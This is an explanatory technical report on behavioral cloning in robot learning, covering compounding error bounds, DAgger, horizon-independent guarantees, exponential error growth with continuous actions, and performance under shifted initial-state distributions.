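# How behavioral cloning copes with changed starting states and noisy demonstrations

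## What behavioral cloning is and what can go wrong with its data

Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a machine to do a task by copying recordings of someone who can already do it. The recordings pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took, and training fits a rule, today usually a neural network, that predicts the action from the situation. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define success in numbers. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that people often find it easier or safer to show a robot a task than to write a numerical score for it, and that a robot can exploit a badly written score. BC is the simplest imitation learning method, and it remains in heavy use. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on BC and its relatives.

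The method's weakness is its data. A recording covers only the situations the demonstrator met, and it preserves whatever the demonstrator did in them, including any mistakes. One example can introduce most of the terms needed to describe these problems precisely.

### A robot arm and a cup

A robot arm must pick up a cup from a table. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the angles of the arm's joints, how far the gripper is open, where the cup is and which way its handle points. A real arm usually has only camera images, which show part of the state, and this partial view is called an *observation*. An *action* is one command to the motors. In Park and Levine's simulated arms, each action is seven numbers that describe a change from the current joint positions. The arm receives 50 actions a second, or 10 in a lighter version.

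An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. At 10 commands a second, a ten-second attempt has a horizon of 100. At 50 commands a second, the same motion has a horizon of 500, and this difference matters once errors begin to add up.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives a probability for each action a in every state s. Some policies always pick a single action, and these are called deterministic. Every episode also has to begin somewhere, and the *initial-state distribution*, p₀, gives the probability of each possible starting state. The arm might always start folded, for instance, while somebody sets the cup down anywhere in a 20-centimeter square. A formula from Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lightly adapted, puts these pieces together and gives the probability of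 a whole episode τ:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here T stands for the *dynamics*, the physics of arm and cup that turns a state and an action into the next state. Each episode starts in a random state. The policy picks an action, the physics produces a new state, and these two steps repeat until the episode ends. How often the arm visits each state is called the *state distribution* of the policy. It depends on the starting states, the policy and the dynamics, so changing any one of them changes which states the arm meets.

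To make a *demonstration*, a person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the state and the person's action at every step. A hand-written program or an already trained policy can also be the demonstrator (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps each yield 5,000 state-action pairs.

A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each step, such as 1 at the moment the arm has lifted the cup clear of the table and 0 at all other times. The *return* is the total reward over the episode and measures how well the attempt went. Here it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a success after 60 steps counts for about 0.55. Discounting also acts as a soft horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps,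 or 100 in this case.

### The cloning objective

BC makes no use of rewards. It takes the M recorded pairs and adjusts the network's weights, θ, until the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. The usual measure of misfit is the *negative log-likelihood*:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

If the policy gives probability 0.8 to the action the demonstrator took, that pair adds about 0.22 to the sum. If it gives 0.1, the pair adds about 2.30. For continuous commands such as joint movements, a deterministic policy can output one action μ(s), and training then minimizes the *squared error*:

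$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j - \mu_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

If a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed variance, minimizing the negative log-likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the squared error.

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the demonstrated actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that some demonstrators grasp by the handle and others by the rim. Both grasps work, but a gripper that aims halfway between them may close on nothing. This is one reason two newer training objectives, diffusion and flow matching, are popular. They train a network to turn random noise into an action step by step, so it can represent several distinct ways of doing the task. These objectives change how well a policy can fit the recorded actions, without changing the recordings themselves.

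Santana describes training as breaking the demonstrations into single pairs, shuffling them, and updating the network's weights on small batches. This discards the order of events and the outcome, so a demonstration in which the cup slipped counts as much as a clean one unless somebody removed it beforehand. Training also penalizes a one-centimeter error in mid-air as much as one at the rim of the cup, although only the second is likely to knock the cup over. The arm never carries out the network's predictions during training, so the learner gets no information about rewards or the results of its own actions.

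For the same reason, a low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence that the policy will work. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) discusses an extreme form of this gap between held-out error and performance in use, which practitioners had often noticed in policies that take their own previous actions as input. In a smooth recording, the arm's last movement predicts its next one very well, so the network learns to rely on it. In use, the last movement is the policy's own, including any mistakes, so each mistake affects the next decision.

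### ALVINN

The first well-known case of the problem involved ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It steered a modified Chevrolet van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. The first version he described, in the paper *ALVINN*, was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labeled with the correct steering. He hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

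He met this problem when he switched to a human driver. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a van that has strayed and needs to return. Pomerleau solved this in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* by generating the missing examples. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimeters, and adjusted the recorded steering to match each shift. With these extra images, the network learned in about five minutes of driving and then steered the van at up to 20 miles an hour.

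The trick requires a simple rule for the right correction. Such a rule exists for a van that sits a meter off center, but it is hard to think of one for a gripper that has just tipped over a cup.

In the same project, the network trained on artificial roads had trouble at a sharp curve when its training roads had been straighter than the test road. Human drivers also sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, so Pomerleau replaced some of the stored examples at random to keep bad ones from accumulating. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, a 2026 paper on cloning, credits the method to Pomerleau and still defines it as the same supervised learning problem.

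### Value, advantage and what reward-based methods receive

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high return. Most of them estimate how good states and actions are. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the arm follows a given policy. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the arm first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

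Suppose the gripper hovers two centimeters to the left of the cup's handle. If it closes now, the arm lifts the cup 30% of the time. If it shifts right first, the arm succeeds 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the two Q-values are 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose also that the demonstrators shifted first in three cases out of four. The value of the state under their behavior is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, so shifting has an advantage of +0.15 and closing immediately has an advantage of −0.45. A policy that faithfully clones these demonstrators closes too early a quarter of the time and succeeds 75% of the time. A method that learned the Q-values would always shift first in this state and succeed 90% of the time.

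Q-values also let a method account for rewards many steps ahead. A Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a reward at the end of an episode can propagate back, one step at a time, to the early movements that made it possible.

All of this needs information that cloning does not use. *Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. As Levine and colleagues define it, the data are collected once, using a *behavior policy* that may be unknown, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training is over. The learner can compare recorded outcomes but cannot find out what an unrecorded action would have led to, so many offline methods deliberately lower their estimates for actions that the data hardly cover, which is known as pessimism.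 *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot's logs that contain no successful insertion of a cup, where adding more failures may never reveal the movement that works.

*Online reinforcement learning* (online RL) lets the learner act during training. The arm tries its current policy, receives rewards, and learns from the states its own mistakes produce. This takes time, wears the hardware, and requires a person or machine to put the cup back after each attempt.

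| Method | Recorded states and actions | Rewards and next states | Results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Yes | No | No |
| Offline RL | Yes | Yes, from the record | No |
| Online RL | Optional | Yes | Yes |

### Three ways to end up grasping air

An arm that closes its gripper on nothing may have reached that point by quite different routes.

When a cloned policy fails, it may have started where the demonstrators did, made a small error, and ended up through its own mistakes in states they never visited. The resulting growth in loss is called compounding error. The policy may instead have started in a state where no demonstration began, so its situation was unfamiliar before it made any mistake. Or the recorded actions may have been wrong or mixed in quality, so the policy learned to do the wrong thing even in familiar states.

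Imagining a perfect fit helps to distinguish these problems. If the policy matches the demonstrators exactly in every state they visited, it makes no mistakes of its own and does not drift when it starts where they started. A cup at the far edge of the table is still a problem, because matching the demonstrators in the states they visited doesn't determine what the policy does elsewhere. If we add demonstrations from every part of the table and the policy fits those perfectly too, the new starting positions stop being a problem, but the arm still fumbles the cup as often as its demonstrators did.

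*Covariate shift* means that the states in training differ from the states in use, while the right action in each state stays the same. This definition, from Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, covers both drift and new starting states. It excludes wrong actions recorded in familiar states, because the error is then in the action the policy has to copy, so Seo and colleagues set noisy demonstrators aside as a separate problem. Accounts of BC often combine these problems. Santana, for example, lists limited networks, scarce data, noisy sensors and imperfect demonstrators as joint causes of covariate shift. The stricter definition is more useful here. Seo and colleagues also show that a shift can arise without any change in the task, for example when a sensor records more often in one room than in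 another and the data overstate how much time the expert spends in the first room.

Real recordings mix these problems. When a demonstrator overshoots the cup, the recording contains a wrong action, but also a state on the far side of the cup and, if the demonstrator recovers, the movement that corrected the error.

A fourth problem is a change in the dynamics. For example, the cup may be heavier than before, or a worn motor may move the arm less than commanded. The same action in the same state then leads to a different next state, and the right action may also have changed. This report does not cover that problem, which has its own literature.

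## How small mistakes grow when a cloned policy acts

A cloned policy that picks a wrong action in only one of every thousand states on the expert's path can still fail often, even if the demonstrator never errs and every test episode starts the way the demonstrations did. That error rate would be excellent for a program that labels photographs, but each of the policy's actions affects which states it reaches next.

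### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Their analysis is easiest to follow with costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the H steps, so that the probabilities sum to Hε.

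Now imagine the expert and the clone acting side by side, from the same starting state and with the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state. The probability that they have parted by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which cannot exceed Hε. Before they part, the clone has no extra cost. Afterward it may be anywhere, and the worst that can happen is an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step. So the expected extra cost at any one step is at most Hε, and there are H steps:

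$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}H\varepsilon\;=\;H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of H counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose a policy has an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, and one mistake spoils the step where it happens and all later ones. The policy loses step t if it has made a mistake at or before that step, which has probability 1 − 0.999^t. Summed over 100 steps, this comes to an average of about 4.9 lost steps, within the bound of 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, as in labeling 100 unrelated photographs, the average would be 0.1 lost steps, about one forty-ninth as many.

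| Steps in the episode | Steps lost if predictions were independent | Steps lost if one mistake spoils the rest | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 106.8 | 250 |

The gap between 4.9 and 10 arises because the example spreads mistakes evenly over the episode, so a typical mistake spoils about half of it. If the clone made all its mistakes on the first step, an average error rate of 0.001 would mean a 10% chance of error there and none later. It would lose all 100 steps in one episode out of ten, which is exactly 10 steps per episode on average. The bound is therefore tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

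The table also shows that, with the same error rate per step, the policy loses more when it issues commands more often. It loses 5% of a ten-second reach at 10 commands a second (100 steps) and 21% at 50 commands a second (500 steps). The increase is smaller if a higher command rate also makes each prediction easier, which it may.

### States that the demonstrations happened to miss

The bound takes ε as given. Part of ε comes from states that the expert sometimes encounters but that are missing from a finite set of recordings. Suppose the cup slides a little in 2% of an expert's attempts. The chance that 50 demonstrations contain no sliding cup is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A clone trained on such a set has no example of the right response, even though the task hasn't changed.

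Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, isolated this source of error by studying a finite set of S states with no similarities that would let a learner generalize. A state that the expert visits at a given step with probability p is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state at that step. This product is small for common states, which the data almost certainly contain, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever matter. It peaks at about 1/(2.7n), when p is near 1/n, so the total chance across all S states is at most S/(2.7n) at each step.

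If the clone guesses wrongly in every unrecorded state and never recovers, the quadratic bound gives a loss on the order of SH²/n. Doubling the horizon H then requires four times as many demonstrations for the same total loss. No offline method has a better worst-case dependence on H when the right action in a state may differ from step to step. The calculation is pessimistic for most robots, because a neural network can often guess the right action from similar states. It is realistic where a small visible difference calls for a quite different movement.

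### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

If a policy fails in states that the expert never visits, one remedy is to let the policy visit them and ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell built DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on this idea. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state along the way, and DAgger trains a new policy on these pairs and all the earlier data. The process repeats with each new policy. In early rounds, the expert can also take over some of the steps so that a poor policy does not spend time in states that a better one would never reach.

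DAgger makes ε a different quantity: the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. The analysis then goes one action at a time. Let the learner act for t steps and the expert finish the episode, and compare this with an episode in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ in a single action. If that action is wrong, the damage is the cost of one mistake followed by perfect play. Call the largest possible damage of this kind μ. Moving the handover from the first step to the last takes H such comparisons, so

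$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\mu H\varepsilon$$

The number μ measures *recoverability*. If the gripper approaches the cup a centimeter too far to the left, an expert can correct this within a few steps, and μ might be 3. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is then 0.3 lost steps instead of 10. If a wrong movement knocks the cup off the table, even a perfect expert cannot save the episode. μ can then be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) accordingly describes quadratic growth as unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can query the expert.

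Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, using images of 25 by 19 pixels. Training the clone on more laps by the human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 labeled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when Mario stood right against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's policies ran into the same obstacles during training, but the expert supplied the right button presses for those situations, so the policies learned to get free.

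DAgger requires an expert who remains available throughout training and can name the right action without being in control. This is awkward for a person watching a robot arm, but much easier when the expert is another program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models, with a teacher policy supplying the labels.

### Why long demonstrations also expose mistakes

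*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that long demonstrations help cloning more than older analysis had assumed. For over a decade before it, the standard view was that a cloned policy's errors grow quadratically with the length of the task, and that interaction with the expert prevents this when mistakes are recoverable. The quadratic bound is correct for a fixed error rate per step, but the paper instead analyzes the error rate a learner would reach after n complete demonstrations.

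Longer episodes leave more room for damage, but they also make a bad policy easier to rule out, because each demonstration contains more steps where it can differ from the expert. The policy in the worked example errs in 0.1% of steps, so it disagrees with the expert somewhere in about 9.5% of 100-step episodes. The chance that it would match 50 demonstrations of that length from start to finish is 0.7%. With 500-step demonstrations, the chance is practically zero.

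For a deterministic expert, this idea yields a short proof. Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Let q be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The candidate survives n demonstrations without a visible disagreement with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Allowing for all N candidates, there is at most a probability δ that any survivor has a q above log(N/δ)/n. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, a disagreement can cost at most R, so the clone's expected loss is at most

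$$R\cdot q\;\le\;R\cdot\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon H. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the clone departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes, with 95% confidence, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. This fraction is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, because both are in the same state until they first disagree. The proof therefore doesn't have to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the clone's, the step that added an extra factor of H in the older analysis.

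Real training rarely matches every recorded action, and then it matters which measure of misfit the training minimizes. If a program counts wrong actions step by step and stops slightly short of the best fit, the factor H can return. The negative log-likelihood, or *log loss*, is safer. Recall that the probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probabilities and the physics. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on what the learner chooses:

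$$-\log p_\pi(\tau)\;=\;-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on }\pi$$

Minimizing log loss over single steps also finds the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most probable. Standard statistical theory then limits how far the clone's distribution over whole episodes is from the expert's. Foster and colleagues measure this with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After n demonstrations the distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, and for a deterministic expert, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times this distance. If training stops a little short of the best log loss, the guarantee weakens in proportion, still without a factor of H.

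### One policy for all steps, or a separate one for each

How does this fit with the lower limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved? The answer lies in the number of candidates. Almost every practical system uses the same network, with the same parameters, at every step. The theory also allows a separate policy for each step, with no shared parameters. If there are N₁ candidates for each step, there are N₁ multiplied by itself H times for the whole episode, and the logarithm of that number is H log N₁. What the learner has to find out then grows with the episode. For deterministic experts, the loss scales as follows, with constants left out:

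| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate policy at each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per episode, such as success or failure | log N / n | H log N₁ / n |
| Up to 1 at every step, so up to H per episode | H log N / n | H² log N₁ / n |

The quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues found is in the bottom right cell. DAgger helps in the right-hand column, because recoverability replaces the full reward range R with μ. With shared parameters, DAgger's best known bound is μH log N / n, which improves on cloning only if μ is far below 1. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, whether or not it queries the expert, can improve on the shared-parameter rate for every set of candidate policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

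Interaction can still help in particular tasks. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can make up for any first action. A clone has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can skip it and learn the easy repair in only a handful of episodes.

The result is worse for a *stochastic* expert, one who sometimes does different things in the same state. Even a perfect copy of such an expert will often pick a different action on a given occasion, so disagreements no longer reveal a bad policy. The learner has to estimate probabilities, and as with estimating the bias of a coin, halving the error takes four times the data. The loss now falls with the square root of n:

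$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here J is expected return, not cost. For tasks that end in success or failure, R is 1 and the horizon still does not appear in the bound. If reward can accumulate at every step, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations must grow with H² even with shared parameters. The bound is smaller when the expert's random choices have little effect on the return.

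Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the episode length in tasks that don't get harder as they get longer. They used Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk using six continuous joint commands, and BeamRider, an Atari game with nine discrete actions. The expert was a trained network, and the clone was a network of the same design that started from random weights. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at 1. As the episode length rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between expert and clone stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank a little in BeamRider, probably because longer episodes contain more recorded pairs.

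In two other tasks, however, the clones did worse as the horizon grew. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In the other, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles, and the decline was slight. In both tasks the expert's network also became more complex with the horizon, as measured by the size of its weights, so log N was growing too. The tests support the theory, but they also show how much a clone's performance over long horizons depends on keeping the difficulty of the task fixed.

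### The conditions behind the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the expert's and the clone's episodes start from the same initial-state distribution and follow the same physics, so it no longer applies if test episodes start from a different distribution. It also covers only how closely the clone's performance matches the demonstrator's, however good or bad the demonstrator is.

Another condition, *realizability*, requires that one of the candidate policies be the expert's, which is harder to meet in practice. A person who sees the cup from an angle that the robot's camera lacks may take actions that no function of the camera image can reproduce, and no amount of data removes that error. Foster and colleagues note that the usual way of measuring such a mismatch brings the factor RH back. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that in partially observable tasks, error grows strongly with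 the horizon for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. Since Foster and colleagues had seen little growth in similar tasks with a realizable expert, the paper suggests that mismatch, more than a shortage of demonstrations, may be the main reason errors compound. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reach the related conclusion that a learner that must make some mistakes has to act in the environment to find out which ones do the most harm.

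The labels also have to be clean. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the rest of the framework in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* but let the expert sometimes act at random. To match the expert's clean behavior from recordings alone, a learner may then need exponentially more demonstrations as the horizon grows.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A policy that chooses among buttons on a game controller can press exactly the right one, but a policy that outputs real-valued joint commands will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is deterministic and the system's dynamics are stable.

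Forgiving here means *stable*, which is when the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at every step. A ball in a bowl is stable, unlike a pole balanced on its end. In the constructions behind their main theorem, the system is stable both without control and under the expert's control, yet a close copy of the expert is not necessarily safe.

A simplified version of their example takes only a few lines. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v, which push on them. The learner does not know which of two systems it faces:

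$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u,\qquad y' = -0.75x + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.875x + 0.75y + u,\qquad y' = v$$

All the demonstrations in this part of the state space begin with x = 0. At x = 0, the expert does the same thing in both systems, u = −0.75y and v = 0, and the recordings look identical. To cancel a deviation in x, the expert would add −1.5x to u in System 1 and +0.875x in System 2, but the recordings contain neither response.

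A smooth clone must respond with u = ax − 0.75y for some a. Each step then multiplies a deviation in x by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.875 in System 2. Any a that stabilizes one system makes the other unstable. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875, so a deviation grows 31-fold in size over 20 steps in either system. Taking no action would be safe, since both systems are stable on their own, but it would contradict the recorded actions. In System 1, the coupling through y keeps x under control, and the copied action −0.75y cancels that coupling.

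The clone still needs an initial error to move it off the line. In the full construction, some episodes start in a separate region where the expert follows a curved function that finite data cannot determine exactly. The clone makes a small error there, so x is slightly wrong in its next state.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a cloned policy's error when it acts for H steps can be at least a constant multiple of 1.05^H times the lowest error achievable on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The theorem covers "simple" policies: smooth functions of the current state, possibly with random noise that has the same distribution in every state. It holds for any method that trains such a policy on the recordings, including offline RL. Reward labels do not help in this case, because the expert's recorded costs are the same in both systems.

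Policies outside the simple class can do better on this construction. In simulation, diffusion policies had smaller errors than ordinary cloning, and executing their actions in blocks of four or eight reduced the errors further. The ordinary clone's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its performance in use got worse. Random commands outperformed all the learned policies, because the effect of a random push on a stable system soon fades.

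For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a worst-case family in which the error of every method that learns only from the recordings grows at least in proportion to 2^H, up to a ceiling. Ten steps are enough for a factor of about 1,000. This holds even if the policy is random, abrupt or equipped with a memory. The proof requires the state to have at least on the order of log H dimensions, and in some one-dimensional unstable systems a clever policy can still keep the error small.

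More varied expert data can prevent the problem. If some demonstrations in the example had passed slightly to either side of x = 0, the recorded actions would have shown whether the expert responds to a deviation with −1.5x or with +0.875x. Simchowitz and colleagues proved more generally that the error of ordinary cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth, and the training error is small enough. The spread can come from natural variation or from deliberate disturbances during data collection.

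### Why the two theories agree

Foster and colleagues count how often the clone disagrees with the expert, while Simchowitz and colleagues measure by how much. With a finite set of actions, enough data can make disagreement rare, so most episodes contain no error that could grow. This is not possible with continuous actions and a deterministic expert. A learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples to within about 1/n and still match it exactly with probability zero. Every episode then contains a disagreement, so q is 1 and the bound R · q is just R, the most the clone could lose anyway. Rounding the commands to a grid makes the set of actions finite but introduces small errors that can grow in the same way.

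Exponential growth is a worst case, however. Foster and colleagues saw no growth up to 500 steps in Walker2d, which has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors stay proportional to the training error whenever the clone itself keeps the system stable. In practice, though, the recordings may not show whether the clone does this.

Later work has studied how often errors grow in practice, mainly through *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts a block of actions and carries out several before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes changing how policies act and how people collect data, because a better learning procedure alone cannot avoid the exponential lower bounds. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati,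 Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking works because it reduces the number of decisions per episode. They trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Chunking reduced compounding error, but a policy that chose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old did as well or better. Making fewer decisions was therefore not essential to the gain.

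*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked how single action errors developed from individual states, both when the policy finished its block of actions and when it replanned immediately. Errors clearly shrank from few states, and growth was common where the measurement was conclusive. Growth was fastest at first and then leveled off, so a single exponential rate does not describe a whole episode. The paper concludes that people who want a policy to recover from its own errors should train it explicitly on such deviations, because standard imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

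## What a change in starting states does to a cloned policy

All the guarantees above assume that test episodes begin in the same states as the demonstrations, and in the same proportions. In use, people may put the cup somewhere else, or the arm may start a task from wherever the last one left it. If the demonstrations include the new starting states and only the proportions have changed, the possible drop in performance is bounded. Without that coverage, there is no bound from the demonstrations alone.

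### Familiar starts in new proportions

Suppose the cup stands on the left of the table in 95% of demonstrations and on the right in 5%. The expert always succeeds. The clone succeeds in 98% of the episodes that start on the left and 60% of those that start on the right, so its overall success rate depends on the mix:

| Episodes with the cup on the right | Clone's success rate | Loss compared with the expert | Upper bound on the loss |
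|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the demonstrations | 96.1% | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 79.0% | 21.0 points | 39.0 points |
| 95% | 61.9% | 38.1 points | 74.1 points |

The policy is the same in every row. Its 96.1% success rate looks reassuring because the starts where it does badly are rare, but those starts already cause about half of its failures.

The bound in the last column follows from a short argument. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, write a policy's loss as an average over starting states. Let p₀(s) be the probability that a demonstration starts in state s, and q₀(s) the probability that a test episode does. Let Δ(s) be the expert's expected return from s minus the clone's. The loss on the new mix is then

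$$\sum_s q_0(s)\,\Delta(s)\;=\;\sum_s \frac{q_0(s)}{p_0(s)}\;p_0(s)\,\Delta(s)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{q_0(s)}{p_0(s)}\;\sum_s p_0(s)\,\Delta(s)$$

The last sum is the loss on the old mix, so the expected loss grows by at most a factor of the largest ratio of new to old start probabilities. With half the starts on each side, this ratio is 0.50/0.05 = 10, which gives a bound of 39 points. The actual loss is smaller because some of the failures come from left-hand starts, which become rarer. A clone that never failed on the left and failed 78% of the time on the right would also lose 3.9 points on the old mix, but it would reach the 39-point bound on the even mix.

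The inequality requires that Δ(s) is never negative, which is true if the expert is optimal from every start. With a weaker expert, the clone may do better than the expert from some starts and worse from others. If it is ten points better when the cup is on the left and ten points worse when the cup is on the right, its average loss on an even mix is zero. The bound would then be zero for any other mix, but the clone loses ten points when every cup is on the right.

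Rare starts tend to have high failure rates because few demonstrations cover them. In the example, 190 of the 200 demonstrations start on the left and 10 on the right. The clone fails on 2% of left starts and 40% of right starts. Both rates are close to 4 divided by the number of demonstrations from that side, the same inverse scaling as in Foster and colleagues' bound for deterministic experts. If the clone has to learn each kind of start separately, a start with share p of the n total demonstrations has a failure rate of c/(np), for some constant c. On the old mix, it adds p · c/(np) = c/n to the average failure rate, however rare it is. On a new mix where its share is q, it adds q/p times as much.

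This also shows why more data helps. With 2,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, the failure rates in this model fall to about 0.2% and 4%, and the clone succeeds in about 96% of episodes even on the reversed mix. With unlimited data, the loss on every familiar start goes to zero, so changing the proportions has no effect.

That conclusion holds only if the model is flexible enough to fit the expert on both sides of the table. Suppose the gripper should close at a height of 10 centimeters on the left and 12 on the right, but the policy can represent only a single height. The height that minimizes squared error is the weighted average, 10.1 centimeters, which is 1 millimeter off on the left and 19 millimeters off on the right. More demonstrations in the same proportions don't change it. Weighting the right-hand demonstrations more heavily would reduce the error on the right but increase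 it on the left.

### The concentrability coefficient

A new mix of starts also changes how often the policy meets every later state. The *concentrability coefficient*, C\*, measures how well the data cover the whole course of the task. Kumar and colleagues define it as the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a)\;\le\;C^*\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here d\*(s, a) is the share of time the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data made up of that pair. C\* equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy and test episodes start the same way as those in the data. It can't be lower, because both sets of shares add up to 1.

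Kumar and colleagues point out that a change in the initial-state distribution raises C\* above 1 even if the demonstrator takes the optimal action in every state. In the cup example, the right-hand starting state is ten times as common in the half-and-half test as in the data, so C\* is 10. Once the arm has lifted the cup, it may follow the same path from either side, which would make the ratio for those later states close to 1, but C\* is still 10 because it is the largest ratio over all states.

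For data from an optimal expert, C\* is never larger than the biggest ratio of start probabilities. It can be much smaller, because a starting state is outside the data only if the demonstrations never pass through it. Suppose all demonstrations follow the same 100-step path and a test episode starts 40 steps along it. The ratio of start probabilities is infinite because no demonstration started there, but every demonstration passed through that state and all the states after it. If we count all steps equally, each state on the remaining path makes up 1/60 of the test episode and 1/100 of the data, so C\* is 1.67.

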